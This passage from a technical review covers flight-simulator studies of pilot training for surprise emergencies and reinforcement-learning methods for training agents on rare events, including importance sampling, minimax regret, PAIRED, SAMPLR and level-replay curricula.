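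The groups differed in what they knew and in how much the runs varied. Pilots in the predictable group heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond. They flew four scenarios, each three or four times, and finished with one type of fault before starting the next. Pilots in the unpredictable group flew 14 scenarios. The failed engine could be on either side, and the moment of failure, the wind and the angle of the jammed rudder all changed. The type of fault changed after every two runs. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and they got the explanation afterwards.

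The researchers wrote all 14 runs in advance and gave them to everyone in the group in the same order. This was still scripted failure injection, although it must have felt more like domain randomization to the pilots. A script can be unpredictable without being random, as long as the trainee doesn't know it.

During practice, the group with unpredictable practice took longer to name a jammed rudder throughout, and longer to name an engine failure during the low passes the first time that fault came up. Much of this difference came from the design of the experiment, because the other pilots had already heard the answer. But an instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the sessions went would have chosen the less effective one.

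The main test was a new emergency that combined faults the pilots had practised. It took place at a different airport, with a short runway, a line of trees and a crosswind. During take-off, the right engine's thrust gradually fell to 40%. Later, as the pilots turned to fly back past the runway, the rudder lost four-fifths of its effect.

Landing was the hard part, and nobody had practised it with these faults. When one engine pulls harder than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side. The pilot holds it straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the movable surfaces on the wings that control roll. Both rely on airflow, so they become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they could no longer balance full power from one engine. A pilot who responded to the roll by adding power, as pilots do when an aircraft is too slow, would make it worse. It was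 safer to keep the speed up or descend steeply with little power. Reducing the good engine's power also helped by bringing the two sides closer to balance.

Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Differences in throttle use may explain these results. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the good engine was at 19% of full throttle on average in the unpredictable group and at 56% in the predictable group. After the rudder weakened, the unpredictable group spent 46% of the remaining flight with the engines at different settings to counter the roll, compared with 18% for the predictable group. In the predictable group, two pilots used different settings only in the wrong direction, and three responded to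 the loss of roll control by adding power.

Pilots from the unpredictable group also rated the emergency as easier to understand and less surprising. They were not reliably quicker to name the faults, and both groups took a little over 20 seconds to call out the engine failure. Their advantage was in understanding how uneven engine thrust affects a slow aircraft.

### An emergency with nothing in common with the practice

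Before the main test, every pilot had flown another surprise scenario, which did not involve the engines or rudder. From lift-off, the airspeed indicator under-read by one more knot every second, while the real speed was normal. A pilot could detect the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's angle, its rate of climb and the feel of the controls.

Here the unpredictable group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Ratings of surprise, startle and understanding were also similar. Both groups did a separate landing exercise before and after the practice, and their handling of the controls improved by about the same amount.

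These results make the main finding more convincing because they make it less likely that the better group simply contained better pilots. Varied practice improved the pilots' use of the principles they had practised, but the experiment gives no evidence that it made them better at handling surprise in general. It therefore provides little support for the emphasis on general competencies in evidence-based training. However, with only nine usable times in each group, the test could have missed a modest general benefit.

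The Delft result somewhat supports Owens and Crocker's assumption that practice with one fault helps with similar ones. Practice helped with a new combination of engine and rudder trouble, which was similar enough to the practised faults, but not with a false instrument reading, which was apparently too different. A designer who wants pilots to cope with faulty instruments should probably include some in the practice.

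### How much weight twenty pilots can bear

The gap in landings is unlikely to be due to chance. Randomly dividing the 11 successful landings between two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 tries. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The results are compatible with a true success rate from about 55% to almost 100% after unpredictable practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice.

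The experiment also combined several changes. Pilots in the unpredictable group had less warning, met more varied details and switched between faults more often, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered. Three of them lost control of the roll during practice, which may have taught them something that the predictable runs did not. The difference in landings remained significant when the researchers excluded these three.

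Time is a more serious limitation. The pilots practised for only half an hour, did not train to proficiency, and were tested almost immediately afterwards and not again. An airline wants to know whether a pilot will still have the skill months later. The experiment also does not show how much unpredictability is best or when to introduce it. A complete beginner might learn little from a fault that nobody has explained.

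Research on simpler skills gives some reason to expect a lasting benefit. In a 1979 experiment, Shea and Morgan taught people three patterns of hand movement for knocking over small barriers. People who practised the patterns in mixed order were slower during practice than those who finished one pattern before starting the next, but they did better in tests after ten minutes and after ten days. Psychologists call this *contextual interference*. One explanation is that learners who keep switching have to choose the right response each time, and so learn which response belongs to which problem. Varying the details within a single task may help for a different reason, which is that learners can more easily notice the details that matter when the others keep changing.

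The benefit seems to shrink outside the laboratory. Brady's 2004 meta-analysis of contextual interference found a much smaller effect in applied settings, such as sports lessons, than in laboratory tasks. A 2024 review by Czyż and colleagues found that mixed practice clearly improved retention in the laboratory but made almost no difference in applied settings. Flying a damaged aircraft is very different from knocking over barriers or serving a ball, so these reviews can't show whether the same is true for pilots, but they are a reason to expect a smaller effect than nine landings against two.

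### Teaching pilots to calm down

Training can also teach the general skill directly, through a short routine that a pilot can use after any surprise. *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) tested one called COOL. The pilot calms down by taking a deep breath and relaxing the shoulders, observes the instruments and reads them aloud, outlines what the problem might be, and leads by choosing a plan. Twelve airline pilots learned the routine and practised it in the simulator, while twelve others flew the same practice scenarios without it.

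Each pilot then faced four emergencies alone: a wing flap that stuck on one side, cargo that broke loose and slid towards the tail, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and an airspeed indicator that drifted. The researchers scored the pilots on immediate control of the aircraft, diagnosis and later decisions.

The COOL pilots made better decisions, such as flying higher to leave more room for error. They met 60% of the criteria for good decisions on average, compared with 34% in the other group. But they met only 55% of the criteria for immediate control, compared with 78%. All 12 pilots without the routine stopped the roll caused by the stuck flap before it became excessive, but only eight of the 12 COOL pilots did. Neither group was better at diagnosing the problem.

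Part of the trouble was that some pilots began the routine too soon. When the cargo slid back, the nose pitched up violently, and the pilot had to push it down at once. Of the eight COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far and whose voice recordings survived, five began reading out the instruments before they had recovered. The researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first, and the pilots had agreed. They may have been unusually eager to use a routine they had just learned, but an emergency routine also has to work for newly trained pilots.

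How pilots learn such a routine also seems to matter. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019), 38 airline pilots learned a different method by video, but only 18% used it in the simulator scenario that followed. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), summarises a study of another method, which found that classroom teaching worked better with simulator coaching than without it. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which some of 40 two-pilot crews received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice for startling events before their test. The other crews did not get that hour, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the lesson's content from that of the extra practice.

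Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed airline pilots who had used a startle method at work (*Recovery from startle and surprise*). In *First Look*, the same four researchers report that pilots like such a method and feel that it helps, but find it hardest to carry out when they need it most. They recommend a short, simple method and more practice in difficult situations. However, pilots' impressions cannot show whether their flying improved, and the COOL pilots also rated their routine highly.

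### Later experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the Delft comparison of predictable and unpredictable practice. Van Oorschot's thesis has 21 pilots and the later analysis has 20, but the design and researchers match, so they almost certainly describe the same experiment. In a 2022 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues judged that a formal meta-analysis of research on that subject was not possible.

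Recent studies have mostly examined how surprise affects pilots, rather than how to train for it. In *Effects of Unexpected Event Urgency and Flight Scenario Familiarity on Pilot Trainees*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 trainees in a single-engine simulator and, in a second experiment, 25 in a less familiar twin-engine one. Urgent unexpected events impaired flying in both experiments. The trainees did better in the familiar aircraft, but it was also simpler, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of practice. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) also varied how startling and surprising the test events were, but did not compare ways to train for them.

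A later experiment compared two kinds of predictable practice. Some instructors worry that pilots who fly into a stall on purpose, ignoring the alarms on the way, will learn to ignore them in real flight. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, had 20 airline pilots practise this way. Another 20 started each exercise with the alarm about to sound and had to recover at once. When an unexpected stall followed, both groups took about two and a half seconds to push the nose down, so the feared delay did not appear. The pilots who had practised flying into stalls pushed less violently than they had before training. They were also better at telling real stalls from false alarms, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they felt under more time pressure. This is weak evidence for letting some practice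 emergencies develop from normal flight, with their early warning signs, instead of starting them all at the moment of crisis.

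## What theory says about training for rare events

For learning agents, mathematics can partly determine how often an emergency should occur in training, and which emergencies to choose when there is time for only a few. An experiment on twenty pilots cannot determine either. A proof holds for every agent and simulator that meet its assumptions, though real training often meets them only roughly.

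### How seldom a rare event turns up

Suppose a fault occurs in each episode independently with probability p. The chance that it appears at least once in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance is about 10% after 1,000 episodes, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. An agent needs to encounter the fault many times to learn from it, and 1,000 encounters would take about ten million episodes.

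A fast simulator can sometimes run that many episodes, but the fault still barely affects the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that fails completely whenever the fault occurs loses at most 0.0001 on average. An equally small improvement in ordinary flight would offset that loss, and random variation between ordinary episodes can easily hide it.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit for the extreme case in which an agent can earn reward only when a rare event occurs. After each episode, *policy gradient*, a common training method, estimates the direction in which to adjust the policy. These estimates are noisy. If the event has probability p, the size of their average is at most √p times their typical size. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that ratio is at most 1 in 100, so the agent must average over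 roughly 10,000 episodes before the signal is as large as the noise.

*FIRE* (2022) describes a learner that decides where to run a computing service and where to keep backups of it. If servers fail in training only as often as they do in reality, the learner may conclude that backups are not worth their storage cost, even though the best policy would keep them.

### Practising faults more often without changing the goal

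One remedy is to make the fault more common in the simulator, but on its own this trains the agent for a world where engines fail more often than they really do. *Importance sampling* removes that bias by giving the oversampled episodes less weight. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the method to Kahn's 1949 work on neutron transport.

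Let p(x) be the true probability of a scenario x, q(x) its probability in training, and f(x) the quantity to be averaged, such as the agent's score. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x),

because the two q(x) terms cancel. A program can therefore draw its scenarios from q, multiply each result by the weight p(x)/q(x), and still get the right average under p. The one requirement is that training gives some chance to every scenario that matters in reality.

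Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this to faults that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a sudden gust or a broken network link. If the true fault rate is ε and the simulator's rate is ε̂, a step with a fault gets the weight ε/ε̂, and a step without one gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). For example, if a fault occurs in 1 real flight in 10,000 but in half of all simulated flights, each simulated flight with the fault counts as 0.0002 of a flight, and each one without it as 1.9998. The weights keep the average correct, while half of the data can now be used to estimate how the agent copes with the fault.

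The weights can cause problems when a fault may occur at any step, because they multiply along the episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the true fault rate is close to zero, and the simulator introduces a fault at 10% of steps. Only about 1 episode in 38,000 then passes without a fault, and that episode gets a weight of about 38,000. An average that depends on a few very large weights may be noisier than one from plain sampling. Frank and colleagues therefore adjusted the simulator's fault rate during the run, so that faults appeared roughly in proportion to their contribution to the expected score. Their proof that the estimates converge to the right values applies only when the policy is fixed and the designer knows the true fault rate.

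Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, extended the idea to a policy that is still learning. Their method alternates between improving the policy, using weighted episodes, and changing the training distribution so that the next improvement will be less noisy. This change tends to favour rare events with a large effect on the score, so the method can find a wind condition that crashes a simulated helicopter without anyone having listed it beforehand. They proved that, under several technical conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A badly chosen training distribution slows convergence but does not prevent it.

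Importance sampling is still used for measurement as well as training. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often language models produce outputs as rare as one in a billion.

These methods make the estimate of the average score more accurate, but they don't change which behavior raises it. If a fault hardly affects the average score, the agent has little incentive to prepare for it, even with perfect weighting. A designer who wants the agent to prepare anyway has to change the scores, the frequencies or the rule for choosing between policies.

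### Average, worst score and worst regret

Suppose an aircraft can follow only two policies. Policy A flies as efficiently as possible but cannot survive any fault. Policy B keeps some height and speed in reserve, which makes every flight slightly less efficient but allows the aircraft to survive one kind of fault. Neither policy can survive a second kind.

| | Ordinary flight (probability 0.998) | Recoverable fault (0.001) | Hopeless fault (0.001) | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
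|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Policy B | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.05 |

A has the higher average score. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, define the ideal result of domain randomization as the policy with the highest average score over the random draws. But designers seldom draw faults at their true rate. If the three scenarios were equally common in training, A would average 0.33 and B 0.62. B has the higher average whenever recoverable faults are more than one-eighteenth as common as ordinary flights. Whoever sets the frequencies therefore also decides how much everyday performance to give up for safety, perhaps without noticing.

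Changing the scores can have the same effect. A crash in the table scores 0, but few operators would consider it only one point worse than a perfect flight. If a crash scored below −49, B would have the higher average even at the true frequencies. The average rule therefore doesn't inherently lead to reckless choices, but it needs scores that reflect how bad a crash is and training that samples crashes often enough to measure them.

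Both policies score 0 in the hopeless fault, so their worst scores can't distinguish them. A *minimax adversary*, which chooses scenarios to minimize the agent's score, would choose that fault every time. The agent would learn nothing from it, just as the hopping robot learned nothing when its adversary could overpower it.

Policies A and B differ clearly in worst regret, the largest shortfall from the best available score. The best available scores in the three scenarios are 1, 0.9 and 0. Policy A falls short by 0, 0.9 and 0, and policy B by 0.05, 0 and 0. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst regret, which is B. The hopeless fault doesn't affect the choice because no policy could score above 0 in it.

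Dennis and colleagues point out that all three rules come from an older literature on decisions under ignorance, where the decision-maker has no probabilities to work with. Averaging with equal weights goes back to Laplace, the worst-score rule to Wald and the regret rule to Savage. They also proved that, in a finite setting, choosing practice scenarios is mathematically the same problem as deciding what to do when the odds are unknown. Suppose a ranking never prefers a policy whose best result is worse than another's worst, and treats two policies as equal if both are certain to give the same result. Then some way of choosing scenarios for each policy reproduces that ranking exactly.

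They also give two small examples in which the older rules go wrong. In the first, one policy scores 0 in both of two scenarios, while another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-score rule picks the policy that always scores 0, giving up a possible 100 points to avoid losing 1. In the second example, there are five scenarios. One policy scores 75 in all of them, which counts as success. Each of five other policies scores 0 in a different scenario and 100 in the remaining four. With equal weights, these risky policies average 80, so averaging ranks them above the policy that never fails. Changing the weights does not help, because at least one of the five will always average 80 or more. The regret rule picks the steady policy, whose largest shortfall is 25 rather than 100.

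The regret rule, however, ignores probability. In the aircraft example, it would still choose B if the recoverable fault occurred once in a billion flights, even though all the flights without the fault would lose 5%. That choice may be sensible when the probability is unknown, but it is hard to defend otherwise.

The result also depends on which policies are available. A third policy that flew like A until it detected the recoverable fault, and then responded as well as B, would score 1, 0.9 and 0, giving it the highest average and no regret in any case. The rules conflict in the example only because no available policy can adapt to the fault in time.

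### How PAIRED estimates regret

PAIRED uses a second learner because the best achievable score in a scenario is rarely known. It trains three neural networks. The *protagonist* is the agent the designer wants to train, the *antagonist* is the second learner, and the *adversary* builds the scenarios. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The adversary chooses the settings of a scenario.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt that scenario several times.
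3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. It adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In the aircraft example, if the protagonist behaved like policy A and the antagonist like policy B, the adversary would receive a reward of 0 for the hopeless fault and 0.9 for the recoverable one. Once the protagonist learned to recover, the adversary would no longer be rewarded for that fault and would have to find another.

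The scenarios should also get harder gradually. If the score includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores more in an easy scenario than in a hard one, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest scenario that the protagonist still fails. As the protagonist improves, the easiest scenario it still fails will be a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues proved two main theorems about this scheme. The first concerns the regret rule itself and has three assumptions:

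- Every score counts as either a success or a failure, and every success scores higher than every failure.
- The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group.
- Some single policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible.

The minimax regret rule then chooses a policy that also succeeds wherever success is possible. Call the gap C. The policy in the third assumption never has a regret larger than the spread within one group, which is below C. A policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least C there, so the rule cannot choose it.

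The aircraft example meets these assumptions. Successes score between 0.9 and 1, failures score 0, and policy B succeeds wherever any policy could. But the second assumption is easy to break. Suppose successes score between 0.5 and 1, and failures between 0 and 0.3. One policy always succeeds, scoring 0.5 both in ordinary flight and with a fault. Another scores 1 in ordinary flight but fails when the fault occurs, scoring 0.3. If these are the only two policies, the first has a worst regret of 0.5 and the second 0.2. The rule selects the policy that fails, because the first policy's mediocre success in ordinary flight produces more regret than the second's high-scoring failure. To get this guarantee, a designer must make the score gap between surviving and crashing larger than any score difference due to style or efficiency.

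The second theorem shows that the protagonist's policy satisfies the minimax regret rule if training reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which none of the three networks could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The theorem also assumes that the adversary and the antagonist could not do better by changing together. The proof treats these two as one player whose gain is always the protagonist's loss, then applies a standard result about such games.

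The assumption that the adversary and antagonist change together matters because, without it, training can settle with the recoverable fault unlearned. If the antagonist has never practised the fault, the adversary gains nothing by staging it, since both learners would crash and the estimated regret would be zero. The antagonist then gains nothing by learning to recover from a fault it never meets. For such cases, Dennis and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every scenario, which is reassuring only if the antagonist is good.

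Together, the main theorems are the basis for a claim that still appears in current work. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that an agent at equilibrium must be capable of "solving all solvable levels", provided that the rewards meet the conditions from the PAIRED paper. This requires that a single policy can solve all those levels, a condition that is easy to overlook and often fails when agents cannot see everything.

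### When rare situations fail to correct a wrong goal

An agent can also perform well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to go to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse still navigates skilfully to the corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, and they call the corner a *proxy goal*.

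Most of the mazes contain no evidence against the proxy goal. Training can correct the mouse only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and two theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues concern how common these mazes have to be. Their share of training is α, and their share in use is β. C is an amount by which a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly can fall short of the best score in such a maze. Real training never finds the perfect policy, so the training process has a tolerance, ε, and may stop at any policy within ε of the best result.

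The first theorem covers training on the average score, with scores between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and loses more than β × C there. A mouse that ignores the cheese can lose at most 1 point in each telling maze, so it loses at most α on average in training, which is within the tolerance. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 training maze in 1,000 (α = 0.001), training stops within 0.01 of the best average (ε = 0.01), and C is 0.9. The corner-seeking mouse loses no more than 0.001 on average in training. If the cheese is always away from the corner in use (β = 1), the mouse can lose more than 0.9 on average.

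The theorem shows that training on the average permits the wrong goal, but it does not show that an agent will learn it. That depends on which of the acceptable policies the training process finds. For example, a mouse might learn to seek cheese because cheese is easier to recognise than a corner.

The result for regret is much stronger. Any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best average score in use, whatever α and β are. In this model the agent sees the whole maze, so an ideal policy has no regret in any maze. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε whichever mazes an adversary picks, and the adversary could pick the same mazes that are met in use. The rarity of the telling mazes no longer matters, because an adversary that looks for regret would choose them as often as necessary.

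The second theorem depends on the adversary being able to find those mazes. Some practical methods only collect scenarios from a random generator, so they cannot find a maze that the generator never produces. In experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that regret-based training could still produce the wrong goal when such mazes were rare enough. The theorem also requires the reward to be correct in unusual situations, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes. If the adversary is only nearly optimal, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall. If the agent cannot see the whole scenario, the bound must include the regret that no policy could avoid.

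The turboprop drill, in which trainees could watch the instructor's power lever instead of the instruments, has much the same structure. An adversary could stage an engine failure without moving the lever only if the simulator had a setting for it. Without that setting, searching for high-regret scenarios would not help.

### Guarantees with limits

All of these theorems apply only to scenarios that the designer's settings can produce. If a flight simulator has no setting for ice on the wings, a policy can have no regret anywhere in the simulator and still crash in ice. A regret-seeking adversary can improve coverage only within the range of scenarios the settings allow.

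Widening the range of simulators weakens the theoretical guarantee on real-world performance. Fickinger and colleagues tighten an earlier bound by Chen and colleagues on how much worse domain randomization can do in the real world than the best possible policy. For M clearly different simulators and episodes of H steps, the bound grows in proportion to M³ × log(MH), so doubling the number of simulators makes it more than eight times as large. This is an upper limit, and the real loss may be far smaller. The proof also assumes that one of the simulators matches reality, which becomes more plausible as a designer adds simulators.

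One alternative is to fit the distribution of random draws to recordings from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution narrows to the true settings as the recordings accumulate. Their real system has fixed properties, but an aircraft's properties change when an engine fails. A distribution fitted to recordings of healthy engines would presumably concentrate on healthy engines and leave out the faults that the agent most needs to practise.

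Another limit of the guarantees for PAIRED and similar methods is that they apply only at equilibrium. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that an equilibrium always exists in a finite game, but that training may never reach it. It is also hard to tell when training has reached it. In practice, engineers train for a fixed number of steps, so only testing can show how close a particular agent came to the behavior the theorems describe.

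Even at equilibrium, an agent may have stopped learning too early. Beukman and colleagues give an example with T-shaped mazes, where the goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm and the agent cannot see which. It scores 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, for an average of 0. An agent that knew the answer would score 1, so the regret is 1 however well the agent plays. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent can see what it needs to. Success there scores at most 0.9 and failure scores 0, so the regret is never above 0.9.

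An adversary that maximises regret will present only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half on the right. The agent has nothing more to learn from them, and it no longer practises the ordinary mazes, which it may still be solving badly. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1, so the minimax regret rule ranks an agent that solves the ordinary mazes no higher than one that fails all of them. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*. An aircraft simulator could have the same problem if two faults produced identical readings but needed opposite responses. The adversary would treat each fault as a valuable exercise because a pilot who knew which fault it was could solve it, but a pilot with only the instruments could do no better than guess.

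Their solution is to play the game in rounds.

1. Train the agent and the adversary until they reach equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the scenarios the adversary has been using.
3. Remove those scenarios and play again with the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that are still open.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every scenario.

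In the example, the agent would first settle on guessing in the T-mazes, then move on to the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that the original guarantee still holds after every round, and that the worst regret in the remaining scenarios never rises. Applying the method exactly requires knowing which observations are possible in which scenarios, and this is often impractical.

It is unclear how common stalled regret is in practice. Beukman and colleagues designed their test cases to produce it, and they report that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. PAIRED, for example, compares the agent with another learner that cannot see the goal either, so its estimate may miss some of the unavoidable regret. More accurate estimates could therefore make the problem worse.

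### Faults that come to seem too common

Frequent practice of a fault also affects what an agent expects. If a warning light is 100 times as likely to come on when an engine has a fault as when it does not, then by Bayes' rule the warning multiplies the odds of a fault by 100. When 1 flight in 10,000 has the fault, the probability of a fault after a warning is about 1%, so nearly all warnings are false alarms. In a simulator where half of all flights have the fault, the probability after the same warning is about 99%.

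An agent trained in that simulator would learn to treat every warning as real, which could be wrong by a wide margin. Suppose the agent can respond to the warning by continuing with policy A or switching to policy B, and the flight is either ordinary or has the recoverable fault. Switching gains 0.9 if there is a fault and loses 0.05 if there is not, so it is better on average only when the chance of a fault is above about 5%. The agent should therefore continue with policy A if the chance is 1% and switch if it is 99%.

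*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem using the example of a self-driving car that cannot see patches of ice. If the training curriculum repeatedly includes ice, the car may learn to drive slowly in good weather. Each icy road may be accurate, so checking scenarios individually would miss the problem.

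Distorting how often scenarios occur in training does no harm if training includes every scenario that occurs in reality and the agent can tell exactly which one it is in. A pilot who can see that a propeller has stopped does not need to know how often propellers stop. The frequencies matter when the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is early in an emergency.

One way to avoid the problem is to draw the hidden conditions at their true rates and let the curriculum choose only the visible ones. The car would then train on difficult roads with a realistic amount of ice. But it would seldom meet ice, so it would again lack the practice the curriculum was meant to provide. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, a method that separates the situations an agent practises from the consequences it learns from. The curriculum may choose a flight with a faulty engine because the agent needs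 practice with warnings. At each step, the method estimates the real probability of a fault, given everything the agent has observed so far. It draws a faulty or healthy engine with that probability, simulates the result of the agent's action, and trains the agent on that result. After the warning light, the engine would be healthy in 99 of 100 updates, even if the curriculum had chosen a faulty one every time.

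Jiang and colleagues proved that at equilibrium, with near-optimal learning, the agent's decisions come close to the best possible average under the true frequencies. This holds for situations that arise in any scenario, however rare. Training directly at the true frequencies gives a weaker guarantee, because a policy can be close to the best overall average and still be terrible in a rare scenario. SAMPLR needs the true frequencies of the hidden conditions and a simulator that the program can reset to any state, which is usually available.

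For the rarest faults, those frequencies are often rough guesses, and the right decision can depend on them. If the engine fault occurred in 1 flight in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the warning would mean a 9% chance of a fault, and switching to policy B would be correct after all. An operator would struggle to tell from its own records which rate is correct, because even at the higher rate there is about a 14% chance of flying 2,000 times without seeing the fault.

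## Experiments in small simulated worlds

The guarantees for regret-based training assume ideal adversaries and agents that have finished learning. To test how real programs perform, researchers mostly use mazes and simple physics worlds, where a computer can run billions of steps and the experimenter can control exactly how rare a situation is. The rare situations in these worlds are stand-ins less complicated than a failing engine, such as a maze that the agent can solve only by finding a key. The results are therefore better evidence about how a training method finds and uses rare scenarios than about emergencies themselves.

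### PAIRED in the maze

In the 2020 experiment that introduced PAIRED, an agent had to find a goal on a small grid while seeing only the squares near it. The adversary built each grid by placing the agent, then the goal, then blocks one at a time. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary, which was trained only to lower the agent's score. They trained five agents with each method and tested each agent ten times on each of several grids it had not encountered in training, including some mazes drawn by people.

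Agents trained with all three methods did well on test grids that differed from the training grids only in the number of blocks, though the minimax agents were clearly worse on grids with 50 blocks. The two hardest tests, Labyrinth and Maze, required long detours. PAIRED agents solved 40% of the Labyrinth trials and 18% of the Maze trials. Minimax agents solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization never solved either.

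Randomly scattered blocks almost never form a corridor, so agents trained with domain randomization had no practice following one. The minimax adversary could simply wall off the goal. PAIRED's adversary built grids with increasingly long routes, and its agents' views of these grids looked much like the inside of a maze, although the program was given no description of a maze.

The fifty trials per method are weak evidence because they came from only five trained agents, with ten trials each. Two agents that always solved Labyrinth and three that never did would also have produced the 40% success rate. Failing in 82% of attempts at a maze is also poor navigation. The experiment matters mainly as history, because it showed that an adversary rewarded for regret could produce useful practice that was missing from random draws.

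Dennis and colleagues also used the simulated hopping robot whose reward fell to zero once an unrestricted minimax adversary could make its task impossible. They tested the trained policies on robots with different masses and amounts of friction. The PAIRED policy coped better with these changes than the minimax policy, which did poorly. This is evidence that impossible practice does harm. They did not try randomly chosen forces, so the experiment does not show whether PAIRED beats random practice.

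### Keeping hard levels and editing them

PAIRED's adversary places dozens of blocks but is scored only on the finished maze, so it cannot easily learn which block made the difference. Learned adversaries also tend to keep building similar levels. A simpler approach is to generate levels at random and keep the useful ones.

Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced this approach in 2021 as *prioritized level replay* (PLR). Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, describe how it works:

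1. Draw some random levels, let the agent attempt them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of limited size.
3. Pick levels from the store, favouring those with high estimates and those the agent has not attempted for a long time.
4. Train the agent on these levels and update their estimates.
5. Keep alternating between new levels and stored ones.

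In the original version, the agent also learns from its attempts at new random levels. In a later version, robust PLR, those attempts serve only to score the levels, and the agent learns only from stored levels.

ACCEL, which Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, also edits stored levels. After the agent has trained on a level, the program makes a few small random changes to it, such as moving a block, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. In a flight simulator, it might start with a useful engine failure at 500 feet, move the failure to 450 feet, and later add a crosswind. ACCEL can reach that combination in steps, whereas a random generator would have to produce it in a single draw.

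Selecting levels helps most when few random levels are useful. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) gave agents random instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, in randomly furnished rooms. Most combinations of instruction and rooms were impossible, often because the rooms lacked a necessary object. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while robust PLR and ACCEL both produced capable agents. One version of ACCEL performed well even though it started only from single rooms with one object and a one-step instruction, and created all harder levels through edits.

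### What the regret estimates measured

PLR and ACCEL depend on their estimates of regret. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the agent with a second learner, but PLR and ACCEL usually have only one agent, so they use its *value estimate*, a running prediction of the score it will get from its current position. One common formula, MaxMC, subtracts the value estimate from the highest score the agent has ever reached on the level, then averages the difference over the attempt. Another, positive value loss, averages how much better than predicted each moment of the attempt goes, counting moments that go worse than predicted as zero.

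Rutherford and colleagues checked both formulas in JaxNav, a simulated world in which a robot drives to a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They took the best agent that PLR had trained there and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it hardly ever solved to those it nearly always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate and did not pick out the levels the agent solved only some of the time. Positive value loss picked them out weakly, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also got a high priority. Agents therefore spent much of their practice on levels they had little left to learn from.

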